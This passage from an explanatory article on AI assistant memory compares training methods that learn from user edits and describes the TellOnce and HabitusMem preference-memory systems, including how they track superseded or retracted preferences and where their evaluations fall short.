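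| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and comparison combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

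Imitation barely helped with summaries when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. No method was best throughout, but the last one, which gradually favours whichever model's drafts need the least editing, was never far behind the best. The study included no real users, who might edit less consistently.

But edits are a poor way to teach the controller rule. Adding one address to a 100-word email changes it by about 1%, so by this measure the draft was nearly perfect. The edit also doesn't show whether the worker added the controller because of the figures, because of Dana, or because the quarter was ending. Training on edits seems better suited to a style that affects every draft than to a rule that applies once a month.

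### Preferences that change

A correctly learned rule can still become outdated. In scenarios where the user later changed an arrangement, Chen and colleagues found that agents with the full history acted appropriately 74% of the time, compared with 40–59% for agents with the four memory systems. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 of 16 real corrections, but in two of those it changed the wrong rule.

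*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records whether each preference still holds. Each entry has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status is "active", "superseded" if a later preference has replaced it, or "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. If the finance team decided to copy the controller's deputy instead, the old rule would remain on record as superseded. If the system overwrote the old rule, the assistant couldn't explain why last quarter's emails went to someone else.

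The scope field keeps exceptions from becoming defaults. In one of the researchers' examples, a user orders oat milk for a single delivery. The memory stores the exact quantity for that order but doesn't apply the choice to later ones.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes these entries after training on examples of inferring, revising and selecting preferences. The agent that uses them stays unchanged. For each new request, the model starts again from the original history and includes only what matters for that request, so a mistaken entry doesn't automatically carry over to the next one. In one of the two benchmarks, if the history is too long to read in full, the system keeps only the beginning, which could leave out the most recent change.

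Lu and colleagues report that their memory system did better than the others they compared, at answering questions and at carrying out tasks such as food orders. On the tasks, agents did better with the system's memory entries than with the full history. The same small model wrote the entries, simulated the user and scored the tasks, so that result would be more convincing with an independent grader.

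None of this helps much if nobody mentions the change. If a new controller deletes her copies without telling anyone, TellOnce keeps the rule, because it removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. HabitusMem could in principle infer the change from behaviour, but only if the history it reads includes recent emails the worker sent without copying the controller.
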